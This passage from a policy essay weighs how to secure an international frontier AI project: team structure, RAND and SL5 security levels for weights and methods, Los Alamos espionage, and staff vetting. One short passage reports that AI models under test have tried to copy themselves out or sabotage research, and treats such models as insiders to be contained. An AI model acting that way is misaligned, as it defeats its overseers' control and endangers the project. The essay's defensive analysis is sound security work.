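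| Work | What has to pass between teams | How well it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Files in an agreed format, with records of where they came from | Well, apart from choosing the final mixture |
| Pre-training | Measurements, faults and changes of plan, often within hours | Badly |
| Later training | New versions of the model and test results, every few days | Partly |
| Evaluation | Access to the model, then results | Well |
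| Safety research | Anything from a few answers to the full weights and methods | Depends on the question |

Data work could be divided the way work on the Space Station was. Japan could prepare Japanese text and Germany engineering records, and neither would need to know how the model was built. The pre-training team would still need to experiment with small models to decide how much of each to use. The project would also have to inspect what members sent, because a hostile member could plant text that gave the finished model a hidden weakness. Countries might disagree about how much checking was enough, much as in NASA's arguments over tests.

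Pre-training needs a single team. Its engineers watch one run on thousands of chips, and when the error rate suddenly rises, they must work out whether the data, the software, the settings or a broken chip caused it. The people who know about each of these should be able to talk to each other immediately. A project could have rival teams test designs on small models beforehand, as wartime Los Alamos pursued two bomb designs in parallel, but it would probably pay for only one full-sized run of the best design.

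Later training is easier to split up. One team could write mathematics problems and another could build programming tasks, each with an automatic way to score the answers. But training on one skill can weaken another, so somebody has to combine the teams' work and retest the whole model after each change.

Evaluators should be separate from developers even where it is inconvenient, because developers who know the test questions may train the model to answer them, perhaps without meaning to. Safety researchers who look for ways to trick the finished model can also work from outside, but those who want to change how the model learns have to work closely with the developers who train it, and will learn most of what those developers know.

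### What the missing links cost

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to consult each other, because each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice. A project with 200 researchers in one open group has 200 × 199/2, or 19,900, such pairs.

Suppose the director splits them into eight teams of 25, and only one liaison from each team may talk to the other teams. Each team has 25 × 24/2 = 300 pairs, which makes 2,400 for all eight. The eight liaisons form another 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, bringing the total to 2,428, which is 88% fewer than before the split.

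This exaggerates the time saved, since nobody in the open group would talk to all 199 colleagues. It does show how much the project would depend on its liaisons. Of the 17,500 pairs of people from different teams, only 28 would still talk directly. An engineer with a question for someone in another team has to ask her liaison, who asks the other liaison, who asks the right person, and the answer comes back the same way. Each step takes time, and details may get lost if a liaison doesn't quite understand the question.

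An engineer may also not know to ask another team for help. Suppose a pre-training engineer notices that the model does badly on every Thursday's batch of data, and a member of the data team knows that Thursday's files come from a different supplier. In an open office they might solve the problem over lunch. In separate teams, neither knows that the other has half the answer. A project that cuts links between teams loses many of these chance conversations, and it can't easily count them because nobody knows to report them.

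If each team had a second liaison, it could still reach the others when one liaison was ill, left or turned out to be a spy. This would raise the number of links between teams from 28 to 112, and the total to only 2,512. However, it would also double the number of people who hear what several teams are doing.

The same arithmetic applies to governments. The Space Station agreement covers 15 of them, which would make 105 pairs if each dealt separately with all the others. Treating the Europeans as one partner reduces this to 10. Jacobs and See warn that a partnership's administrative burden grows much faster than the number of partners, perhaps almost exponentially. The number of pairs grows more slowly than that, roughly with the square of the membership, but doubling the members from five to ten would still raise it from 10 to 45.

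MAGIC, the exclusive project proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would normally have a single secure facility. They concede that this could be inefficient and limit innovation, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they accept that this would make security and control harder.

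The difficulty of dividing the project among several laboratories depends on what each one does. Nine laboratories would have 36 pairs to coordinate, which is manageable. But if each trained its own frontier model on a ninth of the chips, a training run that took one month on all the chips would take nine months, and the project would have nine sets of weights to guard. It would make more sense for one laboratory to do the full-sized training while most of the others did safety research and small experiments. Those laboratories would need far fewer chips, though their staff would still know methods that a rival would want.

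## Choosing how much protection the model and its methods need

A joint project can't guard everything equally well, so it has to decide what is worth stealing, who might try to steal it, and which defences would stop the most capable thieves. The project may lose the model if it underestimates them, but overestimating them will waste money on unnecessary bunkers and drive away researchers.

A project has more to protect than weights and methods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers what goes into a model, which an enemy could tamper with, and what comes out of it, which a rival could imitate. It also aims to prevent sabotage, which can ruin a project even if nothing is stolen.

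### Why weights are worth guarding first

Most discussions of AI security use five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024). RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of everything the developer has spent on chips, data and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would pay only to run it, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

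Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so big. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible assets", since nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or read them out over the phone. A project can make use of the files' size by limiting how fast data can leave.

Suppose the model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 10,000 bytes a second out of the building. Copying out all the weights would take more than six years, but the same connection could carry over 1,500 words of answers a second, enough for a small research staff. If the project served the public and needed a connection a thousand times faster, the weights could be copied out in less than two and a half days. A two-page description of a new training method would get out in a second even on the slower connection.

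### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. It sorted attackers into five groups by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and estimated which methods each group could carry out. Each security level should stop one of these groups and all the weaker ones. The level 5 measures in this table come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, and the others come from RAND.

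| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside testing |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Very few people with access, staff monitoring, two independent layers of defence |
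| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no other devices nearby |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No outside network connection, sealed and shielded rooms, nobody allowed in alone |

Insiders are people with authorised access who might take or leak what the project protects. They have far less money than a criminal gang, but they do not need to break in. RAND put both groups in level 3 because stopping either takes a similar investment.

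Even level 5 doesn't guarantee protection. RAND expects a system at levels 1 to 4 to "likely" stop the attackers that level is designed for, but says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. Its experts largely agreed about what weak attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. RAND also warns that it may have underestimated states, because most of their operations never become public. A leading state can also try again after a level 4 operation fails, since it can run more than 100 of them a year.

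The right level of protection depends on the project's purpose. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, thinks a national AI project would need level 5 only if it were important enough for a rival state to make stealing from it a top priority. MAGIC would clearly be that important, because it would have the world's only advanced models. A bridge-power laboratory close behind the American companies would probably need level 4. EFAI, which can't afford to train a frontier model, might manage with level 3 for now.

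### Work towards level 5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. The draft covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", the most closely guarded parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only software that had passed testing could run there, and researchers would do most of their experiments elsewhere on the network.

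Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and any transfer too large for its restricted connection has to be carried on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites could, for example, exchange updates on disks carried between them once a day. Founders who plan to spread a training run over five campuses may therefore be ruling out level 5 without realising it.

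They also can't buy suitable chips yet. Level 5 needs chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or tampers with the chip itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't design against physical attacks. Chipmakers have to design in security features years before a chip goes on sale. A project whose members have no leading chip designer would have to persuade an American company to add them.

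Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said the task force wanted to make level 5 possible for American laboratories within three years, and ideally sooner. The 2026 draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029, by which time companies should be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. In the draft, level 5 is mainly meant to protect a company that is close to automating AI research. OpenAI expects to achieve this by 2028, so the defences could easily arrive too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes this as the likely outcome unless something changes.

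The same page says current best practice at frontier companies does not reach level 5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, says most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels. Neither judgement is about a particular company.

Governments are still writing the basic standards. In July 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The NIST draft analyses the threats and the gaps in current defences and makes basic recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on the level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3.

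Incidents in 2026 showed that isolation must also contain the AI systems under test. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider. They expect many defences against foreign states to work against such a model too, but their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

### Why methods are harder to keep secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's scheme to algorithmic insights. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person, and the team interviewed eight experts at greater length. Participants rated how feasible each kind of attack was for each group of attackers, and how well various defences would work. The team compared the ratings to see where a level was too weak or too strict. It ended up with 44 kinds of attack, 38 of them from the 2024 study.

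The six additions mostly involve people, such as former employees and strangers who draw out secrets in conversation. Participants named human spying and careless talk as their greatest worry. Only one participant was an AI researcher and one other worked on AI safety, while most of the rest were security specialists. The study is therefore a better guide to how methods leak than to how much the precautions would hinder research.

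Stolen methods can save a rival a lot of computing. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, so it fell to about an eighth every two years. If all of that progress had stayed secret, a rival two years behind could have stolen the methods and trained an equally good model with about an eighth of the chips it would otherwise have needed.

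A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to use stolen methods, so terrorists would mostly want the weights. A state with its own AI industry might prefer the methods, because they would improve every model it trained afterwards.

Unlike weights, methods can't all be kept in one place, and the most valuable ones aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. Workshop participants thought a chat at a party could be enough to give away the idea behind the transformer, the network design used in modern language models. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method just from how a finished model behaves.

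The second study's five levels stop the same five groups of attackers. Each adds to the protection that the weights should already have.

| Level | Main additions for methods | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private copies of models for internal tests, intrusion alarms | Very little |
| 2 | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Little |
| 3 | Formal compartments, document labels, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
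| 4 | Encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, rules on travel and publications | Changes how the organisation works |
| 5 | Complete isolation, no staff shared between top compartments, housing on site | Security comes first, even when work has to stop |

A compartment is a part of the project whose information is closed to staff from the other parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartments more than on any other defence, because a spy in one can't learn everything. They admit that compartments suit AI badly, since researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. A liaison who knows the secrets of two teams would break the level 5 rule if both teams were top compartments. The pre-training team can't easily be divided, so one spy there could still learn a large part of what the project knew.

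The participants also disagreed about how strict security should be. Some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential against states. Hardly anyone denied that strict measures would help or that they would be expensive, but people differed over whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense.

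### What more member states add

Every member will probably want some of its own people on the staff. If each person with access has the same small chance, *p*, of being a spy, the chance that at least one of *n* people is a spy is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is 18% with 200 people and 63% with 1,000. The value of *p* is unknown, but the risk grows with the number of people who have access.

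Unequal screening makes this worse. If 200 of the 1,000 staff come from countries with weaker checks, and each of them has a one in a hundred chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy rises to 94%. The expected number of spies is 2.8, with two of them among those 200. A project therefore gains more by improving screening in the member country with the weakest checks than in the one with the strongest.

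Members' own intelligence services are harder to guard against. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. It warned that developers would find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services carry out operations on their own soil. In a joint project, the host controls the police, the telephone network and the building permits. Other members can appeal to the loyalty of their citizens on the staff, and their officials may sit on the committee that approves the security budget. A member state, as part owner of the project, could combine an insider's access with a level 5 attacker's resources, and none of the five levels was designed for such an attacker.

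Each additional site would need guarding, and level 5 rules apply at every site on the isolated network, including a remote office that holds no weights. More suppliers also create more chances to tamper with equipment. If members insist on contracts for their own companies, as they did at ITER, the project can't simply choose the most trustworthy supplier.

But variety can help if the project plans for it. Thiergart and colleagues want every connection between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. A joint project could buy the devices from companies in two member countries that don't entirely trust each other. Neither government could then read the traffic just by tampering with its own company's device.

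### Whether a joint project could stop the spread

A critic of the Intelsat model thinks it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop technology from spreading from a multilateral project, and that this alone might be a reason not to start one. Supporters answer that the project could admit few members and share only some of its information. They also argue that members would have less reason to develop their own frontier models and perhaps publish them. Some add that a little spreading might be good because it would keep power from concentrating in one place.

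They can also point to government help. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Security Priorities* that AI laboratories face state threats that no company can handle alone. They want governments to share secret intelligence about attackers and to pay for protection that companies can't justify commercially. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a firm that sells AI security services and could profit from some of the paper's recommendations. The argument still seems sound, because a company can't run a counter-espionage service. A joint project could ask several governments for help, though they might hesitate to share their best intelligence with each other.

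Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether replacing several projects with one would make theft harder. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them, and probably better access to government expertise. But it would be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it sooner and with greater force. Some risks grow with the number of people and buildings, and a large enough project could have more of both than the companies it replaced. Governments could also give separate companies strong protection, or require them to provide it themselves.

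The advantage of having fewer targets can be large. Suppose five companies have equally good models and a foreign state has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one. The state then has a 41% chance of stealing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Merging the companies into one project would make theft less likely as long as the state's chance of stealing the project's model was below 41%, even though the project would attract more determined attacks. If the joint project were instead a sixth target with the same 10% risk, the state's chance of stealing at least one model would rise to 47%.

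Forethought finds it unclear whether a single project would reduce the risk of theft overall. It thinks such a project would be better at protecting weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them. Forethought compares Western projects, so it doesn't consider members with competing intelligence services. A single project with many members could be very good at keeping out criminals and still lose its methods to one of those members.

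The critic is probably right about methods in the long run. A joint project can't stop its researchers from remembering what they have learned, and some ideas will leak or occur to outsiders anyway. But a small enclave with a slow connection could plausibly keep the model's weights from getting out, whether its staff came from one country or nine, provided that no government could overrule the guards.

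### Different levels in one institution

The project doesn't have to protect everything at the same level. The Centre for Future Generations makes "multi-level security" one of its requirements for a European project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it considered the weights the more likely target. Protecting the methods more than the weights makes little sense, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods from them.

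A joint project might have an open tier for published safety research and older models, a second tier for current methods, and a small inner tier for the weights. This would suit the Centre for Future Generations' plan for one research hub and separate computing sites, because most researchers would never need to enter the buildings that held the weights. Students and visiting philosophers could work in the open tier without the checks required for the other two.

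Nevo used a similar argument to reassure AI companies. He told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to the weights of the best model, so the level 5 rules would affect only small groups. But the draft standard puts the whole isolated network, including the part where researchers run ordinary experiments, inside sealed rooms that only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort. The draft allows lighter construction for a project that needs to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys. A project that also wanted level 5 protection for its methods would therefore have to put many more people in rooms with the heavier construction.

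Tiers could also divide the members. If the host's citizens filled the inner tier and everyone else worked in the outer two, smaller members would be paying for a model that none of their people could examine. The project could reserve some inner posts for them, but each post would give one more person access to the model. The project would also need someone to decide when a result could move to a more open tier, and that person would face pressure from researchers who wanted to publish and governments that wanted to keep secrets.

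### What strict security costs

Security slows research. The draft standard bans engineers from writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave, so all changes have to wait for testing and approval. A fault in a training run could leave thousands of chips idle until the fix is approved. At the 2026 price of $5.7 billion for a leading cluster, and with chips that last about four years, each idle day wastes roughly $3.9 million. A project could shorten the wait by keeping reviewers on duty all night and approving common repairs in advance.

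Recruitment may suffer more. AI Frontiers notes that a standard American government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. A joint project could hire from more countries than an American one, but it would lose much of that advantage if its members rejected each other's candidates. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, said top engineers who were told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Level 5 protection for methods would require travel restrictions and on-site housing, which are nearly as demanding.

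Founders could limit these costs by preparing for level 5 at the start, building the sealed rooms and negotiating with chipmakers, but running the project at level 3 while its models were well behind the frontier. Weights that leaked in those years would soon be out of date. Methods might stay useful for longer, and a researcher who learned them at level 3 would still know them after the project moved to level 5.

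## Isolating and vetting the researchers

A slow network connection can keep model weights from leaving a building, but researchers take what they know home every evening. To prevent that, a project would have to keep the researchers on site too.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an international project might have to isolate its staff physically for as long as it lasted and let them communicate only through a single, closely vetted channel. *Superintelligence 28* summarises the passage as saying that the project might deserve nearly infeasible security. Bostrom hoped that better lie detection and surveillance would eventually make it feasible. He also pointed out that a project sponsored by many countries could still employ very few people.

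Brundage replied that much of this depends on recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make an AI system more capable. If recalcitrance is low, a small group might go from a promising idea to a very powerful system in one short effort. Brundage thought a highly secretive international project makes less sense if AI is instead "a long and incremental slog". He acknowledged that nobody knew which it would be.

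So far, companies have built frontier AI much as Brundage described. They train a model for weeks or months, release it, learn from how people use it, and start on the next one. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the head of Anthropic as saying that a developer has to give a model to a million people to discover some of the things it can do. An isolated project would lose that source of information. A project that began when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would also have kept its staff inside for more than three years by the end of 2026, with no obvious date for letting them leave.

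Bostrom's case gets stronger if progress speeds up near the end. OpenAI expects to automate AI research by 2028, and a laboratory whose models did most of its research might pull far ahead in a few months. A project could therefore work under ordinary security for years and isolate a small group only for the last training runs. But someone would have to recognise when to isolate the group, and by then many people outside it would know most of the methods.

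### Wartime Los Alamos

The closest precedent is Los Alamos between 1943 and 1945, a closed site in the mountains of New Mexico. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, first planned to put the scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, didn't much mind, but many of the people he was trying to recruit did. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, their opposition forced Groves to accept a civilian laboratory inside an army post, though he reserved the right to impose military rule later.

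Most of the technical staff did not know where they were going or how long they would stay, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *People of Wartime Los Alamos*, and the scientists had instructions to tell their families nothing. A fence more than nine feet high, with barbed wire, an alarm and 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole town. Everyone needed a security clearance and a pass, and wore a coloured badge in the technical area.

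Until the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. The Army then allowed trips nearby, though not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and posted security men in the surrounding towns. Scientists who wanted to visit another laboratory needed permission from Oppenheimer and the security office, and the famous ones travelled under false names. Groves (1943), in *Oppenheimer’s Travel Guidance*, asked Oppenheimer not to fly in any aircraft or drive himself more than a few miles.

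Letters to Los Alamos came to P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe, which was also the address on driving licences and birth certificates. Linn's Stamp News reports that the laboratory's soldiers got a separate box at the end of 1944, when there were too many of them to share, and that non-technical staff used a third. People often describe Box 1663 as the town's only address. Official censorship began in December 1943, months after the first scientists arrived. Residents posted their letters unsealed for the censor to read. Security staff also opened incoming mail, checked every telegram and listened to some long-distance calls.

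Families lived on the site, which made the isolation easier to bear. Residents had more than 200 babies by the end of the war. Groves told Oppenheimer to stop the baby boom, but Oppenheimer, whose own wife was pregnant, declined, according to the Science History Institute's *Life on ‘The Mesa’*.

Elsewhere in the Manhattan Project, Groves compartmentalized information so that most workers knew only what their own jobs required. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos be free to talk to each other, and accepted tight controls at the fence in exchange. Under his rules of June 1943, staff could read any document that would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. He did not regulate conversation, but urged people to think before they spoke.

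Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the whole project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, or of engineering details from the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos badly needed this information.

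An AI project might strictly isolate its pre-training team from outsiders while letting members share information freely with each other. This may suit the team better than restricting what each member knows, because its work is hard to divide into compartments. The drawback is that a single spy on the team can learn nearly everything.

### How the British scientists got in

Nineteen British scientists came to Los Alamos under a wartime agreement between Britain and the United States. James Chadwick led this British Mission, and several members ran research groups. Otto Frisch, for example, ran the group that worked on critical assemblies, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

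James Conant, a chemist who helped direct American wartime research, wanted to keep the British out of the Manhattan Project because secrecy would be hard to control. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) says this worry "proved exactly correct", because the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came with the British Mission. The Americans kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, where the project made its plutonium, but the mission's members learned a great deal about plutonium at Los Alamos because the bomb's designers had to understand it.

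Fuchs was a German physicist who had been an active communist before he fled to Britain from the Nazis. Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, hired him in 1941 for the British bomb project. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how the authorities cleared Fuchs after Peierls vouched for him, despite the concerns of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, by an independent researcher, adds that Fuchs started work before his full clearance came through. When he moved to the Manhattan Project, the Americans accepted Britain's word for him.

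Kassimeris and Price explain that Britain chose to clear many scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime, because winning the war came first. The Americans made similar choices. Their armed forces balked at clearing Enrico Fermi, who was Italian, and officials expected trouble over Oppenheimer because of his political associations. Strict vetting might have kept out Fuchs, but it might also have excluded Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director.

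### What the Soviet sources passed

The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* describes three Soviet sources at Los Alamos. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) used declassified FBI files to identify a fourth. Most of what the spies stole was about implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates.

| Source | Job | What he passed | How | When investigators found him |
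|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist, British Mission | Detailed bomb designs | In person, to the courier Harry Gold | Confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist | Implosion data that confirmed and added to Fuchs's | Direct contact with Soviet intelligence from November 1944 | FBI learned of him in the early 1950s; public in 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Information on implosion | Through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg | 1950 |
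| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Uncertain | Through a New York lawyer, by the lawyer's own account | First hint in 1954; public in 2019 |

The lawyer told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". This account is second-hand and vague, so nobody knows how much Seborer's material mattered.

The laboratory's own security caught none of the four. Years after the war, American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall by reading Soviet cables. Fuchs then identified Gold from photographs, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. Hall refused to confess, and the government wouldn't reveal the codebreaking in court, so he went free. Seborer had already left for the Soviet bloc before the FBI suspected him of spying. MI5 had watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 but found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his contacts.

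The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. That bomb, tested in August 1949, had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested four years earlier.

### Which measures failed and which nobody tried

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that a government can keep a huge project secret. The project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, whose spies never infiltrated it, but Soviet intelligence heard about the bomb plans in September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov also warned Stalin of the danger, because he had noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A joint AI project that hired 100 well-known researchers would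 send much the same signal when their papers stopped appearing.

The fence and the censors were useful against outsiders and careless staff. Nightly patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away. But spies could avoid the censors by passing secrets in person, as Fuchs did when he met Gold at a bridge in Santa Fe, which the travel rules had put off limits.

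The compromise over the colloquium also did little good. It excluded Army technicians such as Greenglass and Seborer, but Greenglass could still describe implosion from what he saw in his own work. The two physicists were among the people Groves and Oppenheimer agreed to admit.

Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union because of their political beliefs, so checks on their bank accounts would probably have shown nothing unusual. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other, so an interrogator who got one of them to confess could not have learned the other names directly from him. The Soviet Union could still compare the information the three men sent.

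Surveillance of researchers worked better than isolating them. In 1943 investigators learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley, so they put the scientists under surveillance and, where they could, had them drafted into the Army and posted away from secret work. The next year the FBI learned of several suspected informants at the Chicago laboratory, who lost their jobs at once. Both cases began with intelligence about Soviet activity that a laboratory could not have gathered itself.

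Los Alamos never tried the complete isolation that Bostrom described. Staff still made trips and visited other laboratories. The Americans also relied on Britain's investigation of Fuchs when they could have done their own, and they had little control over what staff did after leaving. Fuchs joined the British atomic programme in 1946 and continued to spy. Soviet intelligence offered to pay for Greenglass to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university turned him down. Seborer went to work on sonar for the US Navy. In 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk, but a review board overturned the decision three weeks later.

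Complete isolation would have prevented Fuchs's wartime meetings, but he could still have described the bomb from memory when he went home, so the Soviet Union would probably have got the design a year or two later than it did. A delay that long could be very valuable for AI, because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier.

### Clearing staff from several countries

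Most companies check only a candidate's criminal record and previous jobs. A government clearance, as Gekker and colleagues describe it, also covers debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. It may include a lie-detector test, and lying on the forms can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending formal clearances to AI laboratories or borrowing the most useful parts, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services. They also want employers to repeat the checks, because people's circumstances change.

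Two recent cases give reason for concern. North Korean agents have used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to get remote computing jobs at American companies. A court also convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. A better identity check would catch impostors like the North Korean agents, but an engineer who takes the job honestly and steals later can pass any check when he is hired.

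Members of a joint project would also need to trust each other's clearances. NATO countries largely do this already. Each vets its own citizens, and the others accept the result under agreements that match one country's grades of secrecy to another's. This saves time, but a matching grade doesn't guarantee an equally careful investigation. Fuchs got into Los Alamos under a similar arrangement. China is outside these agreements, so a project that included it would have to build a system from scratch.

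The host could instead investigate everyone itself. But it would have trouble checking someone's youth in Seoul or Warsaw without help from the government there, and that government might have sent the person as a spy.

Each member could also have a veto over candidates. If nine founding members each independently rejected 5% of applicants, only 63% would get through (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). If each rejected 10%, only 39% would. The real losses would be smaller because governments would often object to the same people, but some might use the veto to keep out a rival's best researchers.

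A common minimum standard for vetting, with a joint panel that could read the full files, would be better. Governments might find it hard to let foreign officials see their citizens' debts and medical histories. The panel should also investigate each researcher rather than rely on nationality. Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were Americans. Only Klaus Fuchs was foreign, but after his arrest the American senator John Bricker said the case confirmed his opposition to using foreign scientists on atomic projects.

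### Time limits, pay and families

Los Alamos residents had few telephones, but a researcher today can photograph a whiteboard with a phone and send the picture anywhere. A project could ban phones from its offices without requiring researchers to live on a fenced site. Restricting their travel and private communication would be much harder on them, and the project might have to offer something in return.

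Researchers could serve fixed terms, so that nobody has to move for an unknown length of time. But more people would then learn the secrets. A project with 200 posts that replaced everyone every two years would employ 600 people over six years. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be 45%, compared with 18% if the same 200 people stayed throughout. It would be safer to keep the same people and limit their isolation to one training run at a time.

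A project could afford to pay each of 200 researchers an extra $1 million a year. The total of $200 million would be about a seventh of the yearly cost of a leading 2026 cluster, if the cluster's cost is spread over four years. But extra pay wouldn't replace a partner's career or a child's school, so the project could also offer housing, jobs and schooling on the site. Families would then need vetting too, since David Greenglass, who spied on the Manhattan Project, used his wife to carry his information.

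### Restrictions after people leave

Under the MAGIC proposal, scientists would face background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects afterwards. The proposal doesn't say how long the bar would last or whether the scientists would be paid during it.

How long researchers should have to wait before joining a rival depends on how far ahead the project is. Suppose a rival's methods are two years behind when a researcher leaves, and it keeps improving at the past rate, with its computing needs halving every eight months. If the researcher joined the rival after a year, they could still cut those needs by a factor of 2.8 (2^(12/8)). After two years, the rival would have caught up with what the researcher knew on leaving, and those secrets would be worth little.

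MAGIC is a harder case because its members would ban frontier training everywhere else. Rivals might never catch up, so its secrets could stay valuable for decades. The ban would stop former staff from using their knowledge on large models in member countries, so the non-compete clause would matter mostly for smaller models and for countries outside the treaty, whose courts would have little reason to enforce it.

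Even courts in friendly countries might refuse to enforce non-compete clauses. California, where many AI researchers work, doesn't enforce most of them against employees. German law generally limits them to two years and requires the employer to pay at least half the person's former earnings. A treaty could set different rules for the project, but members would have to change their own laws to match. Secrecy laws are easier to defend because they forbid people to reveal particular information but don't stop them from earning a living.

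Human rights law also limits isolation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, family life and correspondence. Governments may interfere with these for national security, but only under a clear law and only as far as necessary. A project could probably justify reading messages sent from its secure offices more easily than reading researchers' letters to their families. Unlike wartime Los Alamos, which could order its soldiers to stay, a peacetime project would have to persuade its staff, because it couldn't detain civilians who resigned and wanted to go home.

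Many international organisations have immunity from national courts, so a researcher with a complaint might be unable to take it to a local court. CERN's staff can take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. A secret project would need a similar tribunal, with judges who could see classified evidence. Otherwise, a researcher who lost her clearance because of a false accusation would have no way to answer it.

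### Whether strict rules drive researchers away

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and make an employer less attractive to the best people. This is plausible, but it is expert opinion unsupported by measurements. The historical evidence is somewhat better, though none of it quantifies the effect.

The dispute over uniforms at Los Alamos is the clearest case, because scientists' objections changed the Army's plan before the laboratory opened. The scientists accepted a fence and later censorship, but they did so during a world war.

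By 1953 the US government was less confident that researchers would tolerate restrictions. Letters from people who had watched American nuclear tests in the Pacific the previous autumn had reached the newspapers, and fourteen of the twenty editorials that officials reviewed criticised the security. In *Censorship at Forthcoming Operation* (1953), the Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to censor personal mail at the next tests. Scientists from Los Alamos objected that it was already "becoming very difficult" to find scientific workers, many of whom spent six months a year away from their families. They warned that further irritations could drive people out and delay the weapons programme.

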